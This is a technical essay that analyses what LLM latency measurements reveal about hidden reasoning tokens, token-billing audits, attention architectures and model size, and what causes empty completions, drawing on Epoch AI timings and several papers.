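Short reasoning is much harder to detect. The half-second difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 at minimal effort is enough time to generate about 600 hidden tokens at the speed in Groq's example, or 23 tokens at 22 ms each. The difference could also come entirely from the models running on different servers.

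Testers can't always turn thinking off in current models. Google Cloud lists low, medium and high thinking for Gemini 3.7 Flash, with medium as the default. Some other Gemini models have a "minimal" level, which Google describes as close to a zero budget. With these models, a tester can compare less thinking with more but can't measure a response with none. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, users see only the final output unless they request summaries of the thoughts.

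### Converting seconds into tokens

Turning thinking off shortened Gemini's delay by about 9.35 seconds. Its visible text arrived in chunks of about 220 characters every 0.358 seconds, or 614 characters a second. At four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is about 153 tokens a second. If the model wrote hidden tokens at the same speed, it wrote about 1,430 of them in that time, but other assumptions give very different answers.

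| Assumed speed | Tokens per second | Hidden tokens in 9.35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Modular's illustration, 22 ms per token | 45 | 425 |
| Gemini's visible text, 5 characters per token | 123 | 1,150 |
| Gemini's visible text, 4 characters per token | 153 | 1,430 |
| Gemini's visible text, 3 characters per token | 205 | 1,910 |
| Groq's example response | 1,201 | 11,200 |

The middle three rows are the most reasonable because they use the same model's speed on the same service. They still assume that the model writes thoughts as fast as it writes a story. The server's load may also have differed between runs with and without thinking. The model probably wrote more than a few hundred hidden tokens, but the estimate is too rough to tell 1,200 from 1,900.

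Many services report token counts, so testers don't have to estimate them from the delay. The usage data in OpenAI's responses, for example, has separate fields for cached tokens and reasoning tokens, which lets a tester check both explanations for an unusual delay.

A count of zero hidden tokens doesn't show that the model answered without reasoning. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, points out that a model can write its steps in the visible answer instead. Several models the paper had marked as capable of reasoning reported no hidden tokens on an ordinary request, while others reported many thousands. The study therefore treats the count as a sign that a model used a hidden channel, not that it reasoned.

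### Can anyone check the reported count?

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes that OpenAI bills customers for hidden tokens as output. Google does too. This gives a dishonest provider a reason to report too many. Customers can't use thought summaries to count the tokens, because a summary can be much shorter than the original reasoning.

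*Predictive Auditing* proposes PALACE, a system that estimates how long the hidden reasoning should have been, so that an auditor can compare the estimate with the bill. *CoIn* (2025) requires more cooperation from the provider, which computes a numerical fingerprint of each hidden token and combines the fingerprints in a hash tree, a structure that lets an outside auditor check parts of the record and detect changes to them. In experiments, CoIn detected inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%.

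*Token Inflation* (2026) argues that such audits share a weakness, a "proxy gap" between the evidence they examine and the computation they are meant to verify. For instance, a provider could rewrite its answers to make PALACE predict longer reasoning. The paper concludes that stronger guarantees would require tying the count to independent evidence of what the machines computed.

Timing has the same weakness, because a provider can delay any response. But a short delay can still show that a bill is implausible. If a service charges for 10,000 hidden tokens but starts its answer after 2 seconds, the model would have had to generate at least 5,000 tokens a second. That would be suspicious if its visible text arrived at 150 tokens a second, unless the service ran many lines of reasoning in parallel. A long delay doesn't confirm a high token count, because the request may have spent most of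 that time in a queue.

### What the first token misses

Some changes to the computation barely affect the time to first token. A common example is speculative decoding, where the large model checks several tokens from a small drafter in one forward pass. As Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, explain, the large model accepts a drafted token v with probability

min(1, p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the probability that the large model gives the token and q(v) is the drafter's. If the drafter gives a token a probability of 50% and the large model gives it 40%, the large model accepts it 80% of the time. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement in a way that keeps its own probabilities intact. Each check yields at least one token, so the output follows the same distribution as before but usually arrives sooner.

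When a model answers directly, speculative decoding mainly changes the gaps between later tokens, because the first token comes from processing the prompt, before drafting can save any time. Someone who records only TTFT will then probably miss speculative decoding.

When reasoning is hidden, those later gaps come before the first visible token. If each pass yielded three tokens on average, the thousand hidden tokens in the earlier example would take about 7.3 seconds instead of 22, ignoring the drafter's own time. The saving also depends on how predictable the text is, so a model may write routine algebra faster than an unusual argument. This makes it even harder to estimate the number of hidden tokens from the delay.

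Even an exact token count wouldn't show what the model wrote. At a steady speed, 1,400 tokens of careful planning take as long as 1,400 tokens of one repeated sentence. Because counting tokens can't detect fabricated reasoning, CoIn separately checks how relevant the hidden text is.

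## Can the delay reveal how a model is built?

A single time to first token is poor evidence about a model's architecture, since a faster chip or a longer queue can change it more than the design does. How the delay grows with prompt length is better evidence. In a model with full attention, each additional token takes longer to process than the one before, while in some newer designs every token takes about the same time. When Epoch AI timed long prompts in 2026, the delay curved upwards for OpenAI's models and rose in a nearly straight line for one of Anthropic's. The companies may have built their models differently, but they might also run long prompts differently on their servers.

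### Attention designs and long prompts

Under full attention, a prompt of T tokens needs about T²/2 comparisons between tokens in each layer. These comparisons produce the squared term in the earlier prefill formula. The rest of the work grows in proportion to T.

Several designs reduce the squared part. In sliding-window attention, a token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a state of fixed size, so the work per token no longer depends on how much text came before. In the version used in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the layer looks up what the state holds for the new token's key, compares it with the token's value, and writes the difference into the state.

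Sparse attention lets a token attend to a limited selection of tokens from the whole prompt. To choose them, the layer usually has to quickly compare the token with every earlier one, so some computation still grows with the square of the prompt length, though it is smaller than in full attention.

Many open models are hybrids, which keep full attention in a minority of their layers. Qwen3.8 has 69 linear-attention layers and 23 full-attention layers, according to LMSYS (2026). *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) lists five sliding-window layers for every full one in MiMo-V2-Flash, and seven linear layers for every full one in Ring-2.5-1T. MiniMax-M2.5 uses full attention in every layer. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that developers fix these ratios when they train the model. The ratios therefore come with the weights and aren't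 a server setting.

The table gives the average number of token comparisons per layer for three invented designs.

| Design | 100,000 tokens | 800,000 tokens | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 5 billion | 320 billion | 64 times |
| Full attention in one layer of four, a 1,000-token window in the rest | 1.3 billion | 81 billion | 61 times |
| A 1,000-token window in every layer | 0.1 billion | 0.8 billion | 8 times |

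The hybrid needs only about a quarter of the comparisons that full attention does, but the number grows almost as fast. An upward curve therefore suggests that some layers use full or sparse attention, but it doesn't show how many.

Even a large change in design can have a modest effect on TTFT. *Priming* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter transformer with hybrids that kept only half of its attention layers. At 128,000 tokens, two of the hybrids still took 74% as long as the transformer, partly because the remaining attention layers dominated prefill and partly because engineers have put more effort into speeding up full attention. In *Token Sparse Attention* (2026), adding sparse attention to prefill cut the time for 128,000 tokens from 31.0 to 24.4 seconds on an A100 GPU, but made prefill slightly slower at 8,000 tokens. These differences are smaller than the eightfold gap between chips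 in the earlier comparison of prefill speeds, so someone comparing two companies' services at one prompt length couldn't attribute a gap this small to architecture.

The prompts also have to be long. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the squared term doesn't match the linear one until the prompt reaches at least 30,000 tokens. *Denoising Surface* (2026) timed LLaDA2.0, a model that uses self-attention, on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens and found that a straight line fit the results well. A tester who stopped at that length could conclude that a model with full attention scales linearly.

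### How Epoch AI timed the models

The study covered GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, with reasoning turned off. The prompts started at 50,000 tokens and went up to 850,000 for the GPT models and 900,000 for the Claude models. The longest took more than ten seconds to process, so network and queueing delays were probably only a small part of the total.

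Every prompt began with the same passage of about 2,050 tokens, followed by a 16-digit number that was different each time, a long stretch of text from Project Gutenberg, and an instruction to reply with the word "OK". Because the number changed, the server could reuse its cache only for the opening passage. Epoch AI checked that the reported number of cached tokens was as expected for every measured request and that no response used reasoning tokens.

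The researchers added the shared opening, which allowed some caching, because Claude's delays had varied a lot in early runs with caching disabled. With the shared opening, Sonnet 5's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a delay from the median) fell from 0.318 to 0.136 seconds at 100,000 tokens and from 0.352 to 0.107 seconds at 250,000. They suspect that the cache made the service send all the requests to the same data centre or group of machines, but they didn't test this.

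They sent requests one at a time over a connection that stayed open, and timed each one until the first non-empty text arrived. They grouped the requests into blocks, each with one prompt of every length in random order. Sol received 5 blocks (30 requests) and Sonnet received 14 (112 requests).

The researchers then fitted this curve to each model's delays:

TTFT = α + βx + γx²

x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. α is the part of the fitted delay that doesn't depend on length. It doesn't measure how long an empty prompt would take, because no prompt was under 50,000 tokens. β covers everything that grows in proportion to length, including uploading and tokenizing the text and much of prefill. γ is the curvature. If it is 8, the squared term adds 0.08 seconds at 100,000 tokens, 2 seconds at 500,000 and 8 seconds at a million. The fit also adjusted for each block, in case the whole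 service was slower at that time.

Because a few requests can be much slower than the rest, Epoch AI fitted the same curve under three different assumptions about the noise. The main method, Student-t regression, reduces the influence of unusually slow requests. A stochastic-frontier model assumes that every request has some extra delay on top of ordinary random error:

measured TTFT = fitted TTFT + random error + extra delay

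The extra delay is never negative and is usually short. A spike-plus-contention model is the same, except that only some requests have the extra delay.

### What the curves looked like

The table gives the main fits and a later one for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI got the 95% intervals from a separate regression, which it repeated on 5,000 random resamplings of the blocks.

| Model | α | β | γ | 95% interval for γ |
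|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.65 | 5.54 | 8.03 | 6.82 to 9.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 11.57 | 10.42 | 8.97 to 13.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.48 | 20.48 | 11.63 | 8.62 to 16.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 13.12 | −0.21 | −1.22 to 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.80 | 20.36 | 1.58 | −6.30 to 9.70 |

All three GPT models have clear upward curvature. For Terra and Sol, the stochastic-frontier and spike-plus-contention models gave similar intervals, so a few slow requests are unlikely to have caused the curvature. Sonnet's curvature is close to zero, and the top of its interval is less than a sixth of Terra's γ.

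The result for Opus is inconclusive because its interval for γ includes both zero and Terra's value of 8.03. Leaving out the block adjustment changes Opus's γ from 1.58 to −0.22, while the values for Terra, Sol and Sonnet barely change. Epoch's main text groups Opus with Sonnet as having much less curvature than the GPT models, but its appendix calls the Opus result inconclusive, which fits the evidence better.

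Comparing Terra and Sonnet at single lengths would be misleading. At 850,000 tokens, the fitted delays are nearly equal:

- Terra: 0.65 + 5.54 × 0.85 + 8.03 × 0.85² ≈ 11.2 seconds
- Sonnet: 0.47 + 13.12 × 0.85 − 0.21 × 0.85² ≈ 11.5 seconds

At 400,000 tokens, the same formulas give about 4.2 seconds for Terra and 5.7 for Sonnet. Someone who timed only the longer prompts might conclude that the models scale alike, and someone who timed only the shorter ones might think Terra's design was more efficient for long prompts. It takes at least three prompt lengths to see the difference. Going from 50,000 to 450,000 tokens adds 3.8 seconds for Terra, and the next 400,000 tokens add 6.4. The same two steps add 5.2 and 5.1 seconds for Sonnet.

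The companies' tokenizers divide text differently, so a million tokens isn't the same amount of text for both. This makes it hard to compare the sizes of β and γ between companies. The difference doesn't affect whether each company's line is straight or curved, because changing the unit of length can't turn a straight line into a curve.

### Can the servers bend or straighten the curve?

A provider can hide the curvature in a full-attention model's delay by using more chips for longer prompts. *Optimizing Long-context LLM Serving via Fine-grained Sequence Parallelism* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports prefill times for Llama 3 8B on different numbers of A100 GPUs. The table compares the times on one GPU with the times when the number of GPUs doubles each time the prompt length doubles.

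| Prompt length | Time on one GPU | GPUs in proportion to length | Time on those GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 1.29 s | 1 | 1.29 s |
| 32,000 | 3.22 s | 2 | 1.67 s |
| 64,000 | 9.05 s | 4 | 2.43 s |
| 128,000 | 29.20 s | 8 | 3.96 s |
| 256,000 | Not enough memory | 16 | 7.02 s |

The times on one GPU curve steeply upward, but those in the last column rise almost exactly linearly, by about 24 ms per additional 1,000 tokens. Each GPU there always handles 16,000 tokens, so the ordinary work it does stays the same. The text those tokens attend to grows in proportion to the prompt, so each GPU's attention work grows linearly. A user who saw only these delays could not tell that the model uses full attention in every layer.

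Providers have good reason to serve long and short prompts differently. In the same test, a 4,000-token prompt took 0.13 seconds on 4 GPUs and 0.39 on 16, because exchanging data between chips added more time than the extra chips saved on calculation. *LoongServe* (2024) therefore adjusts the number of model instances for each request, and Li and colleagues built a system that can also assign more GPUs to the later parts of a prompt. *Prefill-as-a-Service*, from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, describes sending only prompts with a lot of uncached text to a separate cluster with faster prefill chips.

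If Sonnet used full attention, Anthropic would need roughly 18 times as many chips for a 900,000-token prompt as for a 50,000-token one to make the delay grow in a straight line. That would be expensive, and it would probably cause small jumps in the delay because providers usually add chips in groups. But Epoch tested eight prompt lengths, with typical noise of 0.3 seconds, and might have missed those jumps. The timings therefore don't rule out a full-attention model that runs on more chips for longer prompts.

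Using more chips for every prompt, by contrast, lowers γ but keeps the shape of the curve. In *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report that Llama 3 405B takes about 60 seconds for 128,000 tokens and 1,200 seconds for a million on 8 GPUs. On 128 GPUs, it took 3.8 and 77 seconds. The longer prompt took about 20 times as long in both cases, while γ fell by a factor of about 16. γ therefore depends heavily on the hardware, even when the model is the same.

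Splitting a prompt into chunks doesn't remove the curvature either. Each chunk attends to all the earlier ones, so later chunks take longer. In LMSYS's *Pipeline Parallelism in SGLang* (2026), the scheduler uses a quadratic curve to predict the total time and makes later chunks smaller to compensate.

Chunking can change the curve for short prompts when several machines work on different chunks at once. With two machines that each hold half of the layers, and k chunks that take equally long, the time relative to one machine is

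(k + 1) / (2k)

With two machines, a prompt that fits in one chunk takes as long as it would on one machine, and a prompt with four chunks takes 62.5% as long. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* measured 63% to 69% for 8,192 tokens in four chunks of 2,048. At 50,000 tokens, the formula gives 52%, close to its limit of 50%, so two machines working this way would barely change the shape of the curve between 50,000 and 850,000 tokens.

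Software can add curvature too. In *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* (2026), prefill slowed from 114 tokens a second for a 2,000-token prompt to 21 for a 10,000-token one, so five times as many tokens took about 27 times as long. Most of that time went to one inefficient attention routine. The researchers replaced it without changing the model, and on short prompts the new routine produced identical text. A large provider is unlikely to use such slow software, but smaller inefficiencies could raise γ.

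A sudden change at one length could also look like a smooth curve. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 requests above 272,000 tokens. If it also moved those requests to different machines, the delay might start to grow faster at that length. The fitted formula has no term for such a change, so the fit would give a higher γ. Five of the nine lengths tested for Terra are above 272,000 tokens, so one could fit only those five to check whether the curvature remains.

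### What the curves suggest about design

Epoch AI measured how the delay grew with prompt length for particular services. Based on the results, Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic made very different architectural choices, and that full attention contributes much less to Claude's processing of long prompts than to GPT's.

For Sonnet, this is probably the simplest explanation, because linear, sliding-window and some sparse designs would all give a nearly straight line without special treatment of long prompts. But the timings can't distinguish between these designs or rule out a few layers of full attention, which might add too little time to detect.

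Epoch also points to how the companies sell their models. Anthropic charges the same price per token at any length, and its coding assistant supports a million tokens by default. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, shortens the conversation before it reaches 272,000 tokens. These choices suggest that long prompts cost OpenAI relatively more, but the cause could be its servers or its models. Prices also depend on business strategy, and Epoch notes that they don't necessarily reflect costs.

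For the GPT models, the curvature is good evidence of some full or sparse attention, but it doesn't show how much. Dividing β by γ reduces the influence of hardware and gives the length at which the linear and squared terms are equal. Faster chips, or more chips per prompt, should reduce both terms by similar factors and leave this length roughly unchanged. It is about 690,000 tokens for Terra and 1.1 million for Sol. The times from Li and colleagues imply about 40,000 for Llama 3 8B, and the rounded times from Yang and colleagues imply between 400,000 and 500,000 for Llama 3 405B. Both Llama models use full attention, so the tenfold difference comes mainly from size. Without knowing Terra's size, an outsider can't tell from this length whether Terra is a very large model with full attention in every layer or a smaller hybrid.

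The comparison between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol is more informative in one respect, because both come from the same company.

| | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted TTFT at about 50,000 tokens | 1.32 s | 2.34 s |
| Fitted TTFT at about 850,000 tokens | 17.43 s | 15.14 s |
| γ | 11.70 | 4.77 |

GPT-6 Sol closely followed GPT-5.6 Sol. In GPT-6.1 Sol, the curvature fell by 59%. Epoch doesn't give β for these two models, but the figures in the table imply that it rose from about 9.6 to 11.7. Using more chips for every prompt would have lowered both the curvature and β, so it can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI may have replaced some of the full-attention layers or started using more chips for long prompts only.

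New hardware could also have contributed, because chips don't always speed up attention and other work equally. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026), attention ran 1.35 times as fast on NVIDIA's GB300 as on the GB200. A gain of that size would lower γ by 26%, less than half the drop. Epoch published only point estimates for these two models, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

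Epoch AI extended its fitted curves to 10 million tokens, more than ten times the longest prompt it measured. At that length, another 10,000 tokens would add 1.66 seconds to Terra's delay, compared with 0.216 seconds at a million tokens. The same addition would still add only 0.129 seconds to Sonnet's delay if that delay stayed linear. Epoch argues that linear scaling could make it affordable to keep far more of an AI agent's history in the prompt. This depends on delays still following the fitted curves at that length, and on costs growing in line with delays.

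### Estimating the size of a model

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, tried to estimate how many layers and parameters a model has. Their method, NightVision, assumes that attention dominates prefill when prompts are long, which gives

TTFT ≈ c × L × d × T² + constant

where L is the number of layers, d the length of each token's vector and T the prompt length, as in the earlier prefill formula. The factor c depends on the hardware and software. The researchers estimate it from models whose L and d they know, then use it to work out L for an unknown model from how its delay grows with T².

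Timing alone can't give the number of layers, because L and d appear only as a product. A model with 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096 would have the same curve as one with 64 layers and vectors of length 2,048. NightVision estimates d from the probabilities that the service reports for its output tokens. That estimate was off by an average of 23% and required more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, compared with 10 million for the timing. NightVision then estimates the parameter count by assuming that the model's layers have similar proportions to Llama's.

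Tests of the method covered 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the mean error was about 53% for both layer count and parameter count, given an accurate d. An error of that size could make a 32-layer model appear to have 15 layers or 49. Some estimates were much closer, such as those for Qwen2.5 7B, which were off by 16% for layer count and 14% for parameter count. For models with under 3 billion parameters, errors often exceeded 100%, probably because attention didn't dominate their prefill.

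These tests ran under much simpler conditions than those of a commercial service. Each model ran alone on one H100 GPU, and the researchers repeated the timings on H200 and A100 GPUs. They sent one request at a time, so no other users' requests competed for the GPU. They also subtracted the time for a one-token prompt to remove fixed delays, and averaged 100 trials at each prompt length after discarding the extremes. They say they haven't tested the timing estimates in varied serving environments.

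The formula omits, by design, differences between serving systems and the work that grows in direct proportion to prompt length. Ellis and colleagues compensate for the missing linear term by excluding shorter prompts from the fit. That may be reasonable for the small models they tested, but in Epoch's fits the linear term still accounts for 42% of Terra's delay and 55% of Sol's at 850,000 tokens, and for nearly all of Sonnet's. NightVision would treat Sonnet's linear growth as attention work and return a meaningless layer count.

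Hybrids cause a similar error. The Qwen3.5 models needed a different value of c because only some of their layers use full attention. With the usual value, a 32-layer hybrid that uses full attention in a quarter of its layers would appear to have about eight layers. A tester would have to know what type of model it was before choosing the right value.

The researchers also tried to correct for different hardware. When they calibrated the method on an H200 and applied it to an A100, and the reverse, the average error was about 50%, similar to the error on a single type of GPU. But the correction requires timings of several models on the target hardware, and an outsider usually can't run models of known size on a closed provider's machines. The outsider also may not know how many chips process each request. If someone calibrated the formula on 8 GPUs and the provider used 128, as in the two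 tests of Llama 3 405B, the estimate would be about a sixteenth of the true number of layers.

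## What does a latency figure mean when the prompt or the completion is empty?

An "empty-prompt completion" can mean an answer to a prompt with no text or an answer that has no text. In the first case, the time to first token mostly reflects the servers and any hidden reasoning. In the second, there is no time to first token to report because no visible token arrives.

There don't appear to be any published measurements of TTFT for empty prompts. The closest case is the one-token prompt that Ellis and colleagues timed so they could subtract fixed delays. But roughly what such a figure would include can be inferred from how servers handle requests.

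### What the model receives

A model needs at least one input token before it can predict the next one. When a user sends an empty chat message, the chat template supplies input tokens. The table shows an invented but typical template.

| Part of the input | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Marker for the start of the text | 1 |
| Hidden system prompt | 0 to several thousand |
| Markers and label that open the user's turn | 4 |
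| The user's text | 0 |
| Marker that closes the user's turn | 1 |
| Markers and label that open the assistant's turn | 4 |

Without a system prompt, the model receives ten tokens. A system prompt of 2,000 tokens would add about 80 ms of prefill for the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, unless the server had cached it. So two services could take different times to answer an "empty" prompt because of text the user never sees.

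Interfaces for plain text completion have no chat template. When the prompt is empty, some tokenizers still add a start token, but otherwise the server has to insert a token or refuse the request. OpenAI's older completions interface inserts its end-of-document marker if the developer leaves out the prompt, so the model writes as if it were starting a new document. vLLM has returned an error for a prompt with no tokens. An error can come back quickly, and a script that times any response could record it as a very short time to first token.

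Benchmarking tools don't always record what the model received. NVIDIA's AIPerf doesn't count special tokens in the prompt length, so it would log zero tokens and a prefill throughput of zero for an empty chat message. vLLM's benchmark for text completion replaces its own count with the server's whenever the server reports one.

### Why the figure is only a rough floor

An empty prompt still passes through nearly the whole serving system. *Life of a Request in vLLM V1* shows that every chat request in vLLM goes from the program that handles web connections to a separate one that runs the model, and the result returns the same way.

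An empty prompt shortens prefill, but only up to a point, because the chip has to read the model's weights even for a single token. *Efficient LLM inference solution on Intel GPU* (2024) timed Llama 2 13B on prompts of 32 to 4,096 tokens. With standard software, the time to first token rose only slowly up to 128 tokens, then doubled each time the prompt length doubled. With the researchers' own software, which moved a quarter as much data to and from memory, the slow rise continued up to 512 tokens. An empty prompt with ten template tokens may therefore take nearly as long to process as a short question.

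For a client sending a short prompt, other delays are often longer than prefill. In Groq's example response, the request spent far more time in the queue than in prefill. Gaikwad states that prefill makes up most of TTFT for short prompts when the load is low, which can be true when the timer is inside the engine.

If the model answers directly, the delay for an empty prompt is a rough minimum for the delay on other prompts sent by the same route at about the same time. It is rough because load changes, so a real question sent when load is low can get a faster answer than an empty prompt sent when load is high.

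A reasoning model may write hidden tokens even when the user's message is empty. If a model set to high reasoning effort took several seconds to respond to an empty prompt, it could have spent most of that time reasoning.

If the prompt is empty, any hidden tokens the model generates before its first visible token would be a response to the template, the system prompt and the missing message. The delay therefore wouldn't measure idle or spontaneous thought. The server doesn't run the model for a user between requests, so there is no earlier activity to detect.

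### Why an empty prompt makes a poor baseline

Testers can't put random text at the start of an empty prompt to avoid cache hits, because the prompt would no longer be empty. Ten template tokens are too few for a cache match at OpenAI, but a long system prompt could produce one. In that case, the first request in a series might include the full prefill while later ones don't. A gateway could also store the whole answer and return it without running the model.

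Repeating an empty prompt also can't connect a delay with what the model computed about a prompt, because the tester has to change the prompt and see whether the delay changes too. If 100 empty prompts took between 0.3 and 2 seconds, the differences would come from the servers or from varying amounts of hidden reasoning, since the input was the same every time.

The difference between the delay for a real prompt and the delay for an empty one would mostly reflect the prompt's length, not thinking time. For a 5,000-token prompt to the 8-billion-parameter model, the difference would be roughly 200 ms whether the text was a hard question, a recipe or a page of random letters.

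A neutral prompt with the same number of tokens is a better control, because it accounts for both serving overhead and length. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut used the server's token count to bring their filler prompts to the right length. vLLM's benchmark can compare its count with the server's and shorten prompts that are too long, but it doesn't lengthen ones that are too short. Small mismatches don't matter for long prompts. In Epoch AI's study, which used prompts of at least 50,000 tokens, the reported lengths were always 2 tokens below the planned length for OpenAI and 6 below for Anthropic.

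The control prompt should start with its own random text and ask for the same short answer as the real prompt. A reasoning model may still produce reasoning about meaningless filler, so the tester should also compare the number of reasoning tokens.

### Why a fitted intercept doesn't help

Instead of sending an empty prompt, a tester could time longer prompts, fit a curve to the delays and extend it to zero tokens. The answer depends on the type of curve. Epoch AI fitted both quadratic curves and straight lines to the same delays, and the table gives the value of each fit at zero tokens, in seconds.

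| Model | Quadratic fit | Straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.65 | −0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | −0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.80 | 1.60 |

For an empty prompt, the straight line gives a delay of −0.28 seconds, which is impossible because Terra can't start answering before it receives the request. The line is wrong because Terra's delay grows faster as prompts get longer, so a straight line fitted to it is too high in the middle and too low at both ends. At 375,000 tokens, the line gives 4.5 seconds and the quadratic curve 3.9. At 50,000 tokens, the line gives 0.35 seconds and the curve 0.95, and the gap widens as the prompt gets shorter.

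The quadratic curve fits Terra's delays much better, but its estimate of 0.65 seconds is also extrapolated from prompts of 50,000 tokens or more, and OpenAI might process very short prompts on different machines. For Sonnet, the two fits agree to within 0.03 seconds, but only because its delays grow almost linearly over the lengths tested. Finding the delay for short prompts requires timing them directly.

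### Why a completion can be empty

Servers usually report a finish reason, a short code for why the model stopped. This code helps distinguish four common causes of an empty completion.

| Cause | What happened | Usual finish reason | What the total time mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate end token | The model's first token marked the end of its answer | Normal stop | Serving overhead and prefill |
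| Token limit | Hidden reasoning used up all the tokens allowed | Length | The size of the limit |
| Filter | A safety check withheld the text | Content filter | How much the model wrote before the filter acted |
| Broken stream | The connection closed before any text arrived | None | When the connection failed |

A model produces a special end token when its answer is complete, and the server removes this token from the text. If the end token comes first, the model has processed the whole prompt and produced a token, but the user sees nothing. A timer on the server can record a TTFT for this response, but a client that waits for visible text can't.

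Developers have run into the token limit by accident. *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down* describes occasional empty responses from an open OpenAI model, with no error message. Lowering the reasoning effort and raising the token limit helped. The post's "working theory" is that the model had spent its tokens on reasoning before it reached the answer. That would explain why both changes helped, but the post doesn't mention checking the number of reasoning tokens. A reply suggested looking at the finish reason.

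*Process Notes*, a software project's log from January 2026, attributes empty responses from GPT-5.2 to the same cause. The developer also looked into timeouts. Some proxies, which pass data between client and server, close a connection if no data arrives for a set time. Long hidden reasoning can trigger this if the server sends nothing in the meantime.

When hidden reasoning uses up the token limit, the total time depends mainly on that limit. At 22 ms per token, a limit of 100 tokens stops generation after about 2.2 seconds. Every question that uses up the limit will take about that long, so similar times don't show that the model processed the questions in the same way.

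### Do empty answers reveal a boundary in the model?

Pal (2025), in *Textual Emergence and the Void*, interprets empty completions as a sign that a model has reached the limit of what it can represent. The paper doesn't measure latency. Pal asked GPT-5.1 to predict exactly what Claude Sonnet 4.5 would say in reply to five questions about consciousness and related topics. With a limit of 400 tokens, four responses were empty, and the fifth was an 807-character refusal that explained why the model couldn't make the prediction. The paper is listed as peer-reviewed on Pal's website, but Zenodo, the repository that hosts it, doesn't peer-review uploads.

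Pal reports a probability of 2.4% as evidence that the pattern isn't random. But a token limit would also produce a non-random pattern, because it affects the questions that lead to the most reasoning. At four characters per token, the one visible answer took about 200 tokens, which leaves at most 200 for reasoning. If the model reasoned about twice as long on the other four questions, it would have had no tokens left for an answer.

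Pal later reported similar results from more models in a forum post under the username rayanpal_. He defined a "void" as an empty string that used tokens and wasn't an error or a refusal.

| Model | Token limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | Empty for all 18 Semitic words tested, never for factual controls |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | Empty for all 18 characters tested, mostly Chinese, for concepts such as emptiness |
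| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Answered 13 of the 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | Answered everything |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | Empty for everything, including "Hello" |

A two-token limit explains the Gemini results better than a conceptual boundary does. A greeting doesn't require the model to represent anything difficult, but two tokens are too few for a model that reasons before it answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was released before Google's models reasoned by default, answered every prompt under the same limit.

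Hidden reasoning is a less likely explanation for Claude, which normally reasons in a separate step only if the developer turns this on. The single token may have been an end token or part of a character. Some tokenizers split a Chinese character into several tokens, and a server that can't display a partial character may return nothing.

The factual controls show that the prompt's content made a difference for GPT-5.2, but content also affects how long a model reasons. If the model wrote 20 reasoning tokens for a factual question and 150 for an abstract word, a 100-token limit would produce this pattern.

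Pal's later preprint, *Cross-Model Semantic Void Convergence Under Embodiment Prompting*, claims to rule out the token limit as the cause. It reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 consistently returned nothing when told to embody concepts such as the void, but answered control prompts normally. It also claims "token-budget independence", meaning that changing the limit didn't change the result. This would be strong evidence if the largest limit left plenty of room for both reasoning and an answer.

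Someone who tried the prompt "Be the void." through OpenRouter got a different result. Without a token limit, the model wrote 153 reasoning tokens and then answered "∅", the symbol for the empty set. With a limit of 100, it used all 100 tokens on reasoning and returned nothing.

This replication shows that the token limit can cause a "void", but it is one user's report, and OpenRouter may use different default settings from the developers' own services. If Pal's requests ran with reasoning turned off, an immediate end token would be a more likely cause. That is plausible because the model was instructed to output only what the concept itself would express, and silence is an obvious answer for the void. More concepts produced empty answers when the prompt explicitly allowed silence, so the instructions clearly had some influence, although the preprint describes the effect as separate from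 ordinary instruction-following.

The preprint's main results were the same in all 30 runs. This consistency is weaker evidence than it would be at a higher temperature, because the runs used a temperature of zero, where the most likely token is chosen even if its lead is narrow. If the end token had a probability of 30% and the next most likely token 29%, almost every run would still produce an empty completion.

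The finish reason and the number of reasoning tokens for each response would show whether an empty response came from a used-up limit or an immediate end token. The delay is less useful. At 22 ms per token, the unlimited run in the replication would show its "∅" after about 3.4 seconds, while the limited run would end after 2.2 seconds with no text. The empty response would be quicker only because the limit cut the reasoning short.

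### How empty completions change the average

Suppose a tester sends 100 questions to a reasoning model with a 400-token output limit. In 80 cases, the answer starts after an average of 5 seconds, close to the median that *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* reports for GPT-5 at low effort. In the other 20, hidden reasoning uses up the limit and the response ends after 9 seconds without any text. The mean TTFT depends on whether and how the tester counts those 20 cases.

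| Treatment of the empty responses | Calculation | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Record them as zero | (80 × 5 + 20 × 0) / 100 | 4.0 s |
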